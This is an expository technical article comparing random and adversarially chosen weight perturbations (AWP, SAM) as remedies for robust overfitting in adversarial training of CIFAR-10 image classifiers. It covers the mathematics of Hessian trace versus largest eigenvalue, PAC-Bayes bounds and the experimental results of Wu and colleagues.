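# Random versus adversarially chosen weight perturbations in adversarial training

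## Adversarial training and the two ways to perturb weights

Adversarial training teaches a neural network, usually an image classifier, to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too little for a person to notice but enough to make the network answer wrongly. The method alters each training image to raise the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, and then trains the network on the altered image. The network learns to resist attacks on the training images, but much of this resistance does not carry over to new ones. One remedy is to also perturb the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The perturbation can be random noise, or it can follow the direction that raises the loss fastest. Finding that direction takes extra computation, so it matters whether it works better than noise.

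### The min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They had a small network that read 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, and a single-step attack cut that to 6.4%. Their answer was to put the attacker inside the training objective. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_w$ with weights $w$, and a loss $\ell$, training solves

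$$\min_w \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_w(x_i'), y_i).$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the altered image $x_i'$ with the highest loss, changing no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this loss low. $\rho(w)$ is the robust loss.

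Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^t), y))\big).$$

Each step shifts every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. PGD-10 means ten such steps. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 pixels square. The usual limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels each at this limit. Their wider network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

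Adversarial training updates the weights using the ordinary gradient computed on the attacked images, even though the robust loss contains a maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this for a smooth loss. It shows that differentiating with respect to the weights while holding the worst-case input fixed gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the robust loss still fell steadily.

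Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack. PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. The paper introduces AutoAttack, a stricter test that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these also uses a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish in this way. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. AutoAttack was run on more than 50 published classifiers and gave a lower robust accuracy than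 the original papers had reported for all but two of them. For 13, the drop exceeded ten points.

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two training methods. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which introduced weight perturbations chosen to raise the loss, lists results for plain adversarial training and for MART, a variant that gives more importance to misclassified images. MART has higher accuracy than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 (58.56% against 56.10%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (51.10% against 52.60%). Differences of one or two points under PGD alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

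### Robustness that does not carry over

In one run, Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), using PGD-10 as the attack in both training and testing. The network's final robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a robust generalization gap of 41 points. They note that the corresponding gap in ordinary training on clean images stays below 10 points.

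Longer adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked this accuracy throughout training. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8% under PGD-10 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the robust loss on training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Between the best checkpoint and the last, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on the much larger ImageNet, where the perturbation limit was 4/255. Ordinary training rarely shows this decline, and practitioners routinely train for as long as their compute allows.

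The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, matched TRADES, a more elaborate method whose inventors had reported 56.6% accuracy under the same attack. Standard regularizers, such as penalties on large weights, did no better than stopping early. A weight perturbation can easily beat the last checkpoint of an ordinary run, which has already lost robustness, so the best checkpoint is the harder comparison.

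Recent explanations of robust overfitting look at what the network relies on to fit the last stubborn training images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that late in training the network drops features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because these also raise the score of the wrong class. Two papers from 2026 point instead to particular images:

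- Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of one design in six different ways and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that every one of them misclassified at its best checkpoint. For a simplified two-layer network they proved that training on such images ends in memorized noise, which an attacker can then exploit.
- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Networks that had trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy on attacked versions of those images; networks that had not scored 0%. That is memorization in a very pure form.

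These accounts concern images and features. One plausible link to the weights is that a network needs finely balanced weights to memorize individual images, and a small perturbation would disrupt that balance.

### Why disturb the weights

PGD chooses a separate perturbation for each image, which affects the loss on that image alone. All images share the same weights, so perturbing the weights changes the loss on the whole training set. Wu and colleagues describe the image perturbation as a local worst case and the weight perturbation as a global one, and they argue that training should guard against both.

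Perturbing the weights is meant to guide training toward flat regions of the robust loss, viewed as a landscape over all possible weight settings. The landscape for new images resembles the one for training images but doesn't match it exactly. If training ends in a narrow valley, a slight mismatch puts the network partway up a steep wall, whereas in a broad valley the same mismatch raises the loss only slightly. The idea is older than adversarial training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces it to 1997 work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, along with a supporting argument from coding theory. In that argument, weights in a flat region can be rounded with little effect, so they can be recorded in a short description, and networks with short descriptions tend to overfit less.

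For a perturbation $v$ of the weights, the training objective splits into two parts:

$$\rho(w+v) = \rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary robust loss. The bracketed term is the rise in loss when the weights move by $v$, which is small where the landscape is flat. Minimizing the left-hand side pushes both terms down. Both need to be small, because the landscape can also be flat around a network that has learned little. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape but not the highest test robust accuracy, because it stopped training at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images.

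### One training step of each kind

Nothing so far says which $v$ to use. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) aims for the worst one within a size limit, while random weight perturbation takes whatever the noise supplies. Written as objectives,

$$\text{AWP:}\;\; \min_w \max_{v} \rho(w+v), \qquad \text{random:}\;\; \min_w \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho(w+v)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ denotes the average over draws of the noise. In code the two differ by a single operation. The table sets out one training step on a batch of images, with $w_l$ for the weights of layer $l$, $\gamma$ for the relative size of the perturbation and $\eta$ for the learning rate.

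| Stage | AWP | Random weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack the images | Run PGD on every image in the batch | The same |
| 2. Choose a direction | Compute the gradient $g_l$ of the batch's robust loss for each layer | Draw Gaussian noise $d_l$ for each layer |
| 3. Set the size | $v_l = \gamma \lVert w_l \rVert \, g_l / \lVert g_l \rVert$ | $v_l = \gamma \lVert w_l \rVert \, d_l / \lVert d_l \rVert$ |
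| 4. Take the update gradient | Compute the gradient $h$ of the loss on the attacked images at $w+v$ | The same |
| 5. Update | $w \leftarrow w - \eta h$ | The same |

In the third stage, AWP normalizes the gradient, so the gradient's magnitude does not affect the perturbation's length. Wu and colleagues also allow several smaller ascent steps. After each step, a projection shrinks any layer's perturbation that is longer than $\gamma \lVert w_l \rVert$ back to that length. With their default of one step, the step length equals this limit, so the projection changes nothing.

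In the last two stages, the trainer computes the gradient $h$ at the perturbed weights $w+v$ but applies the update to the original weights $w$. It removes $v$ first because otherwise every AWP step would begin by moving the weights in a direction that increases the loss, which could cancel the update's progress.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does the same thing in ordinary training, where the images are not attacked. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives SAM's objective as a min-max over the weights and describes applying the gradient from the ascent point to the original weights as an approximation that makes the method efficient. The worst perturbation changes slightly whenever the weights change, but SAM holds $v$ fixed while differentiating. Random noise largely avoids this issue because its direction doesn't depend on the weights.

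AWP's direction also depends on the batch. Stages 2 and 4 use the same attacked images, so the perturbation is the one that most increases the loss on those images taken together. Random noise doesn't depend on the batch and takes almost no extra compute, whereas finding the ascent direction requires one more forward and backward pass through the network.

A method can scale the noise either by rescaling each draw to an exact length, as in the table, or by setting the standard deviation of each entry. The two are nearly equivalent for large layers, because the length of a Gaussian vector with $N$ entries varies by only about $1/\sqrt{2N}$ of its average, or 0.07% for a layer of a million weights. Random perturbations with the same $\gamma$ therefore have almost the same size and differ mainly in direction.

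### Why size is relative

The limit on the weights is a percentage, unlike the fixed limit on pixels. This is partly because typical weight values differ from layer to layer, so a fixed amount that barely affects one layer could ruin another. The deeper reason is that very different weights can describe the same network.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) illustrates this with a two-weight network, $f(x) = w_2(w_1 x)$, whose output depends on the weights only through their product $w_1 w_2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, because both multiply the input by 1. Adding 0.1 to every weight makes the first network multiply by $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$ and the second by $10.1 \times 0.2 = 2.02$, so the second looks far more fragile under a fixed perturbation. Increasing each weight by 10% instead makes both networks multiply by 1.21, which removes the spurious difference.

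In deep networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this to object to flatness arguments in general. They proved that any minimum with nonzero curvature in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can be rescaled to make its sharpest curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes, and so without changing its performance on new data. Flatness measured without accounting for the scale of the weights therefore cannot by itself explain generalization.

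Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) also showed this problem in practice in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with small batches and with large ones. The small-batch solution looked flatter without weight decay, a routine pressure toward small weights, but the large-batch solution looked flatter with it. Small batches generalized better in both cases. The apparent flatness changed because the scale of the weights changed. That scale had no effect on the output because these networks used batch normalization, an operation that rescales each layer's output to a standard range.

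Their remedy, filter normalization, draws a random direction and rescales it so that each filter's part of the perturbation has the same norm as the filter itself. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer. With this normalization, sharpness tracked test error well, and better than when they normalized whole layers. That makes sense, because the rescaling trick also works on a single channel, where one filter can grow while the weights applied to its output shrink. A per-layer limit therefore still leaves a mismatch between filters in the same layer. Wu and colleagues normalize by filter when they plot the landscape and by layer when they limit AWP, so values of $\gamma$ from two papers are comparable only if both used the same normalization.

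### Two versions of the question

Even with perturbation size defined, there are two ways to ask whether direction matters. One is to ask whether perturbing weights in the loss-raising direction trains a more robust network than perturbing them in a random direction at the same $\gamma$. The other is to ask whether the loss-raising direction still gives a more robust network when each kind of perturbation uses the $\gamma$ that suits it best.

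A step along the gradient raises the loss much faster than a random step of equal length, so a size that works well for AWP may be too small for noise to have any effect. Suppose noise needs a perturbation a hundred times larger to affect the network as much as AWP does. If both methods were compared at a size that works well for AWP, AWP would win because the noise would do almost nothing. This would show that direction matters at that size, but not whether noise at a hundred times the size trains an equally robust network, which is what someone choosing between the methods wants to know.

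A search for the best noise level can miss it if the range is too narrow, and noise large enough to affect the loss may also stop the network from learning. Wu and colleagues trained with both random and adversarial perturbations over a wide range of $\gamma$, from 0.0001 to 2, where 2 means a perturbation twice as large as the weights.

Which method works better can also depend on the size of the weight errors the trained network later faces. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with random weight perturbation as ways to prepare networks for random errors in their weights, which are likely on future low-power hardware. SAM beat every setting of the random method when those errors were small, but did poorly when they were large.

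## What the mathematics predicts

A weight perturbation changes the loss through the loss's slope at the current weights and through its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A gradient-ascent step raises the loss mostly through the slope, while random noise raises it almost entirely through curvature and so must be much larger to have the same effect.

### Slope, trace and largest eigenvalue

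Let $L(w)$ be the loss on a batch of attacked images, as a function of the network's $d$ weights. For a small perturbation $v$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v.$$

The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is a $d \times d$ table of second derivatives. The curvature along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top H u$. It is positive where the loss bends upward, as it does across a valley, and zero where the slope stays constant.

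Suppose $v$ has length $r$ and points in a random direction. Uphill and downhill are equally likely, so the slope term averages to zero and only curvature remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w+v)] - L(w) \approx \frac{r^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)}{2d}.$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along any $d$ perpendicular directions, so $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$ is the average curvature.

An ascent step of the same length follows the gradient, $v = r g/\lVert g\rVert$, and raises the loss by

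$$L(w+v) - L(w) \approx r\lVert g\rVert + \frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

For small $r$ the slope term dominates, unless the weights are at or near a stationary point, where $g = 0$. At a minimum only the curvature term remains, and the worst direction is the one in which the loss curves upward most sharply. The curvature in that direction is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, so the largest possible rise is $r^2 \lambda_{\max}/2$.

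The largest eigenvalue can be far larger than the average curvature. For example, if a network has 11 million weights and its loss has a curvature of 50 along 100 directions and is flat along all the others, the largest eigenvalue is 50 but the average curvature is only 0.00045. A step in the worst direction then raises the loss 110,000 times as much as a random step of the same size does on average, because most of the random step lies along the flat directions.

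In the training step, the attacked images stay fixed while the weights move, but an attacker who could attack again after the move would reach a loss at least as high. The robust loss in the formal objective therefore has the same slope at $w$ as the loss on fixed images, and at least as much curvature in every direction. Earlier studies plotted the loss landscape using images attacked at the original weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* points out that this severely underestimates the loss at the perturbed weights, and uses newly attacked images at every plotted point.

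### A worked example

In a network with $d$ = 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/3,300. A random step therefore moves only about 1/3,300 as far along the gradient as an ascent step of equal length, and half the time it moves downhill.

Suppose that the weights and the gradient both have norm 1, the average curvature is 0.01, and the curvature along the gradient is 10. These illustrative values don't come from a trained network.

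| Perturbation | Length | Change from slope | Change from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent step | 0.005 | +0.005 | +0.0001 |
| Random noise | 0.005 | about ±0.0000015 | +0.0000001 |
| Random noise | 1 | about ±0.0003 | +0.005 |

An ascent step of length 0.005 raises the loss about 40,000 times as much as random noise of the same length does on average. To match the ascent step, the noise needs a length of 1, which is 200 times as long and equal to the norm of the weights. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measured a ratio of the same order on a trained network.

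The ratio of 200 isn't a fixed exchange rate. Ignoring the small curvature term, an ascent step of length $a$ has the same effect as noise of length

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\,a\,\lVert g\rVert}{\mathrm{tr}(H)/d}}.$$

An ascent step four times as long needs noise only twice as long to match it, so the ratio of noise length to step length falls from 200 to 100. The ratio also changes during training, as the gradient shrinks and the curvature changes. Because no single factor converts a good AWP setting into a good noise setting, an experimenter has to tune the noise separately.

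### What each objective penalizes

Training with random noise minimizes the average loss over perturbations, which to second order is $L(w) + r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2d)$. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller trace has the lower objective.

Away from a minimum, the worst-case objective is roughly $L(w) + r\lVert g\rVert$, which penalizes steep slopes. Among exact minima, the penalty is $r^2\lambda_{\max}/2$, so the objective is lowest where the curvature in the sharpest direction is smallest.

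The slope of the loss probably matters during most of adversarial training. The network in the run described earlier still misclassified 16% of its attacked training images after 200 epochs. AWP also computes its direction from a single batch, where the gradient generally wouldn't be zero even if the gradient over the whole training set were.

The contrast these expansions suggest, in which noise lowers the trace and AWP lowers the largest eigenvalue, doesn't fully hold, because AWP and SAM don't exactly minimize the worst-case loss. They take one step along the gradient, so they appear to minimize the loss after that step, $L(w + r g/\lVert g\rVert)$. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that for small $r$ this objective favors minima whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small. Very close to a minimum, the direction of the gradient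 depends on which side the weights approach from. An optimizer can therefore place the weights where the gradient points along the direction of least nonzero curvature. The ascent step then hardly raises the loss, however sharply the loss curves in other directions.

### What the training step does

In practice the training step doesn't minimize the loss after the ascent step exactly either, because it holds $v$ fixed while differentiating. The full gradient of $L(w+v(w))$ has two parts:

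$$\nabla L(w+v) + \left(\frac{dv}{dw}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L(w+v).$$

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. To save computation, they kept only the part of the gradient without $dv/dw$. Including the other part made performance worse in an initial experiment, which surprised them.

To leading order, the part of the gradient that SAM omits is proportional to $r^2/\lVert g\rVert$. This term is negligible while the gradient is large, but it grows without limit as the weights approach a minimum, so SAM follows a different path near minima from an optimizer that takes the full gradient.

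Random noise avoids this problem. If the noise has a fixed scale, each noisy gradient is an unbiased sample of the gradient of the average loss. To second order in $v$, it is

$$\nabla L(w+v) \approx g + Hv + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla(v^\top H v).$$

On average, $Hv$ is zero and the last term is $\frac{r^2}{2d}\nabla\mathrm{tr}(H)$, which pushes the weights toward a smaller trace. In any single step, however, $Hv$ can be much larger than this push, so noise training reliably moves the weights in the right direction only over many steps.

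Wen and colleagues analyzed how SAM moves the weights when each step uses the whole training set. They assumed that the minima form a smooth connected surface, like the floor of a winding valley, that the loss curves more sharply in one direction than in any other, and that the learning rate $\eta$ and the perturbation length $r$ are very small. Under these assumptions, the weights first descend to the valley floor, much as in ordinary gradient descent. They then drift along the floor toward places where the largest eigenvalue is smaller, over a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta r^2)$.

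The drift happens because the gradient comes to align with the most sharply curved direction. In a bowl-shaped valley, the ascent step makes each update overshoot the floor, so the weights bounce from one side to the other. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the bounce settles at a distance of $\eta r\lambda/(2-\eta\lambda)$ from the floor. Sharper directions produce larger bounces, and the sharpest one eventually dominates. The movements back and forth across the valley then cancel, leaving a small term $\frac{r^2}{2}\nabla\lambda_{\max}$ in the gradient. Subtracting this term moves the weights along the floor toward lower $\lambda_{\max}$. One approximation makes the objective favor the wrong eigenvalue, and the other happens to correct that error.

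Wen and colleagues proved that when SAM uses one training example per step, it instead lowers the trace of the Hessian, the same quantity that random noise lowers. Their proof covers networks with a single output number that fit every training example exactly. At such a fit, the loss on one example is curved in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. Lowering the largest eigenvalue for each example therefore lowers the average of these traces, which is the trace for the whole training set.

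They illustrated the difference with a loss that has four weights. Two of them, $y$ and $z$, measure the distance from the valley floor. The other two determine $P$ and $Q$, the steepness of the valley in those two directions:

$$P\,y^2 + Q\,z^2, \qquad P > Q > 0.$$

The loss is zero whenever $y = z = 0$. At those points, $P$ determines the sharper curvature and $Q$ the gentler one. All the tested methods reached zero loss quickly and then drifted. SAM on the whole loss ended where $P$ was smallest, and SAM on one of the two terms at a time ended where $P+Q$ was smallest. Gradient descent on the exact loss after an ascent step ended where $Q$ was smallest.

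In the extreme case of single examples, the ascent penalty is $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2$ and the noise penalty is $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2d)$. Choosing the worst-case direction therefore makes the penalty $d$ times as strong but doesn't change which minima it favors. Noise $\sqrt{d}$ times as long would have the same effect. For 11 million weights, that is 3,300 times as long, if the small-perturbation formula still held at such a length.

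Adversarial training uses batches between these extremes, commonly of 128 images, and the proofs don't extend to them. Wen and colleagues explained that if two batches have different sharpest directions, no single setting of the weights can make each batch's gradient line up with that batch's sharpest direction. They left intermediate batch sizes as an open problem. Their single-example result also doesn't cover a classifier with ten classes, because it has ten outputs and the loss on one image can curve in several directions. There is therefore no firm mathematical reason to expect AWP to lower only the largest eigenvalue, or only the trace.

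### The generalization bound

The theoretical argument for AWP rests on a generalization bound, which limits the error on new data using quantities from the training data. Wu and colleagues took theirs from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to networks with randomly perturbed weights. For Gaussian noise $u$, the average robust error of the perturbed network on new data is, with high probability, at most

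$$\rho(w) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\big\} + C,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the noise relative to the weights, the number of training images and the required confidence. The bracketed term is the average rise in robust error under noise. Wu and colleagues replaced that average with a maximum over perturbations, on the ground that an average can't exceed the maximum. They concluded that AWP controls the bound by keeping the maximum small, and that this justifies the method.

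The inequality means that a small maximum guarantees a small average, but the average can also be small while the maximum is large, as in the network with only 100 curved directions. Wen and colleagues pointed out that the bound motivates minimizing the average directly. Wu and colleagues said they used the maximum for efficiency and effectiveness. They may well be right, given how weak the signal from noise is, but this is a claim about optimization that the bound doesn't support.

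Replacing the average over random noise with a maximum also makes the bound much looser. Foret and colleagues derived a similar bound for SAM by first proving it for Gaussian noise, then taking the maximum over a ball just large enough to contain nearly all of that noise. The ball's radius is therefore about the length of the noise. In the worked example, an ascent step of length 0.005 raised the loss 40,000 times as much as noise of the same length, so the maximum would overstate the average rise by at least that factor.

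This bound is too loose to guarantee anything for networks of ordinary size. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that its right-hand side exceeds 1, and so does not constrain an error rate, whenever $\lVert w\rVert^2 > r^2(e^{4n/d}-1)$. With 11 million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this condition holds for every perturbation shorter than about seven times the norm of the weights. The largest perturbation Wu and colleagues tried was twice the norm of the weights.

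Foret and colleagues also extended the bound from the noisy network to the network without added noise, by assuming that adding Gaussian noise doesn't lower the test error. They expect this to hold for a fully trained network, though it need not hold for arbitrary weights. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a newer bound that also starts from Gaussian noise and makes the same kind of assumption.

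Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested whether the bound ranks the methods correctly. The bound is tightest for random noise, looser for a single worst-case perturbation over the whole training set, and loosest when each batch of 128 images has its own worst-case perturbation. If a tighter bound meant better generalization, the per-batch version should do worst, but in their experiments with ordinary training it was the only one that improved test accuracy substantially. This result favors ascent steps over noise, but it also means that the bound can't explain why ascent steps succeed.

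AWP doesn't compute the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one ascent step with a 100-step search on ordinarily trained networks. With batches of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the longer search raised the loss up to ten times as much. A low loss after one ascent step therefore doesn't guarantee a low maximum, and the argument from the bound is incomplete without that guarantee.

### A formal link between the average and the maximum

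The two objectives are related by more than an inequality. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, Möllenhoff and Khan (2022) treated the average loss under Gaussian noise as a function of the Gaussian's parameters. They replaced that function with its tightest convex bound, using a construction from optimization theory called the Fenchel biconjugate. The resulting objective, which they call a relaxation, is never below the original.

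The construction involves a search over all Gaussians for the one with the highest average of a certain quantity. An average can't exceed the highest single value, and a narrow enough Gaussian comes arbitrarily close to it, so the search reduces to finding the worst single point. A maximum appears in this way even though the starting point was an average. With the noise level $\sigma$ fixed, the new objective for the mean weights $m$ is, up to a constant,

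$$\max_{\epsilon}\left[L(m+\epsilon) - \frac{\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + \frac{\delta'}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, with strength $\delta'$. The rest is SAM's worst-case loss, except that a penalty on long perturbations replaces the strict limit on their length. Möllenhoff and Khan proved that for every SAM radius and weight penalty, there are values of $\sigma$ and $\delta'$ for which this objective has the same minimizers as SAM's.

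The theorem assumes that the Gaussian has the same fixed variance in every direction, and that the loss is continuous, bounded below and no larger than some quadratic function. It also assumes that the worst perturbation uses its full permitted length at a stationary point. The theorem concerns the exact maximum, whereas SAM in practice uses a single ascent step.

Most importantly, the equivalence is between SAM and the relaxed objective, which can differ considerably from the average loss. Take a single weight $m$ with loss $am^2/2$. Averaging over noise gives $am^2/2 + a\sigma^2/2$, so the whole curve moves up without changing shape. The maximum in the relaxed objective gives

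$$\frac{a}{1-a\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m^2}{2} \qquad (a\sigma^2 < 1),$$

which leaves the lowest point at zero and makes the sides steeper. Both objectives respond to the curvature $a$, but in different ways.

The theorem therefore doesn't imply that noise training and SAM find the same network. In discussing why noise had performed worse in experiments, Li and colleagues argued that real networks don't attain the relaxed objective and that the practical algorithms only approximate their original objectives. The link does make it less surprising that both methods can lead to flat regions, and it gives the noise level and the SAM radius the same role.

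### Why large noise can keep training from settling

Li and colleagues describe a reason to increase the noise. Averaging over noise smooths the loss, but the known guarantee is better than for ordinary training only when the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise on each weight exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. Here $\alpha$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change.

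They also derived a limit on how well noisy training converges. It applies to a loss with a finite $\beta$, batch gradients with variance at most $M$, and a learning rate that shrinks as $\eta_0/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. After $T$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(\mathbb{E}[L(w_0)]-\mathbb{E}[L(w^*)])}{\eta_0\sqrt{T}} + (2\beta M + \beta^3\sigma^2 d)\,\eta_0\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\beta^2\sigma^2 d,$$

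where $w_0$ is the starting point and $w^*$ the best solution. The left-hand side is the average squared gradient, which approaches zero if the weights settle at a stationary point.

The quantity $\sigma^2 d$ is the expected squared length of the noise, written $r^2$ above. In the middle term, it acts like extra variance in the gradient and slows convergence, although more steps eventually remove this effect. The final term, $2\beta^2\sigma^2 d$, doesn't shrink with $T$ because moving the weights by $r$ can change the gradient by as much as $\beta r$. Once the true gradient is smaller than that, an update computed at the noisy weights may no longer point downhill.

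The length is squared, so the penalty for large noise rises quickly. Noise 200 times as long as an ascent step, as in the worked example, has 40,000 times its squared length. Li and colleagues call this a trade-off between generalization and convergence, and reduce both noise terms by mixing in the gradient at the unperturbed weights.

The constant term also appears with adversarial perturbations. In *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, Si and Yun (2023) studied SAM with a fixed perturbation length $r$, as in practice. For a smooth loss that need not be convex, their bound for full-batch training includes a constant $\beta^2 r^2$. They also constructed examples in which SAM fails to reduce the squared gradient norm below order $r^2$. Earlier proofs of full convergence let the perturbation shrink during training or left out the gradient normalization.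 SAM's advantage over random noise here is that it needs a much smaller $r$.

The bound for random noise is an upper limit, and training can do better. On a purely quadratic loss, the noise adds $Hv$ to each gradient, which averages to zero, and a shrinking learning rate gradually removes its effect, so the weights converge to the minimum despite the constant term in the bound. The bound therefore doesn't prove that large noise prevents a network from converging. But real losses aren't quadratic, and even when the extra variance eventually averages out, it slows training, and a run of 200 epochs may end before the averaging is complete.

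### Beyond small perturbations

The second-order expansion is accurate only near $w$. An ascent step with 0.5% of the weights' norm may be short enough, although the kinks in ReLU networks make even that uncertain. Random noise with the same norm as the weights is clearly too large. It is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it makes up about half the squared norm of the perturbed weight vector. The slope and curvature at $w$ don't determine the loss that far away.

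For a smooth loss and Gaussian noise of any size, there is an exact formula. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w+v)] - L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{tr}\,H(w+\sqrt{s}\,z)\big]\,ds.$$

Large noise therefore penalizes the trace of the Hessian averaged over the region that the noise reaches. Two networks with the same trace at their trained weights $w$ can differ greatly in this average, and measuring the Hessian only at $w$ wouldn't reveal the difference.

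The mathematics predicts that an ascent direction has a far stronger effect than noise of equal length, but not whether this difference remains when each method uses its own best size. Whether noise can flatten the robust loss enough before it disrupts training depends on the shape of the loss far from $w$. The mathematics also doesn't fully connect flatness to robustness on new images. Wen and colleagues list as an open question whether the training loss, the norm of the weights and the trace can together bound the test error of an unperturbed network, even in ordinary training.

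## The direct test inside adversarial training

The mathematics does not settle whether random noise can match AWP when each method uses its best perturbation size. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports the main experiment on this question. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with PGD-10 as the training attack, PGD-20 as the test attack and an image perturbation limit of 8/255. They compared AWP with random weight perturbation at relative sizes γ from 0.0001 to 2.

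### Noise and ascent at different sizes

Wu and colleagues first checked how strongly each perturbation affects a network already trained with plain adversarial training. Random noise clearly raised the robust loss only at γ = 1, where the noise has the same norm as the weights. At γ = 0.3 and 0.6, the loss stayed close to its unperturbed level. AWP at γ = 0.005 raised the loss more than random noise did even at γ = 1, a perturbation 200 times as large.

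They then trained networks with each perturbation and plotted the loss landscape around the final weights. Noise flattened the landscape only at γ = 0.6 or more, and it needed γ = 1 to roughly match the flatness AWP reached at γ = 0.005. Adding noise at γ = 0.6 to the finished network had barely changed its loss, so even a weak perturbation can change the final weights when it is applied at every step of a long training run.

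A flatter landscape did not make the noise-trained networks more robust. AWP significantly raised robust accuracy on test images for γ between 0.001 and 0.01. Noise left it almost unchanged up to γ = 0.3 and lowered it from 0.6 onward. At those larger sizes, the network had trouble learning even the training images, and its robust accuracy on them also fell sharply.

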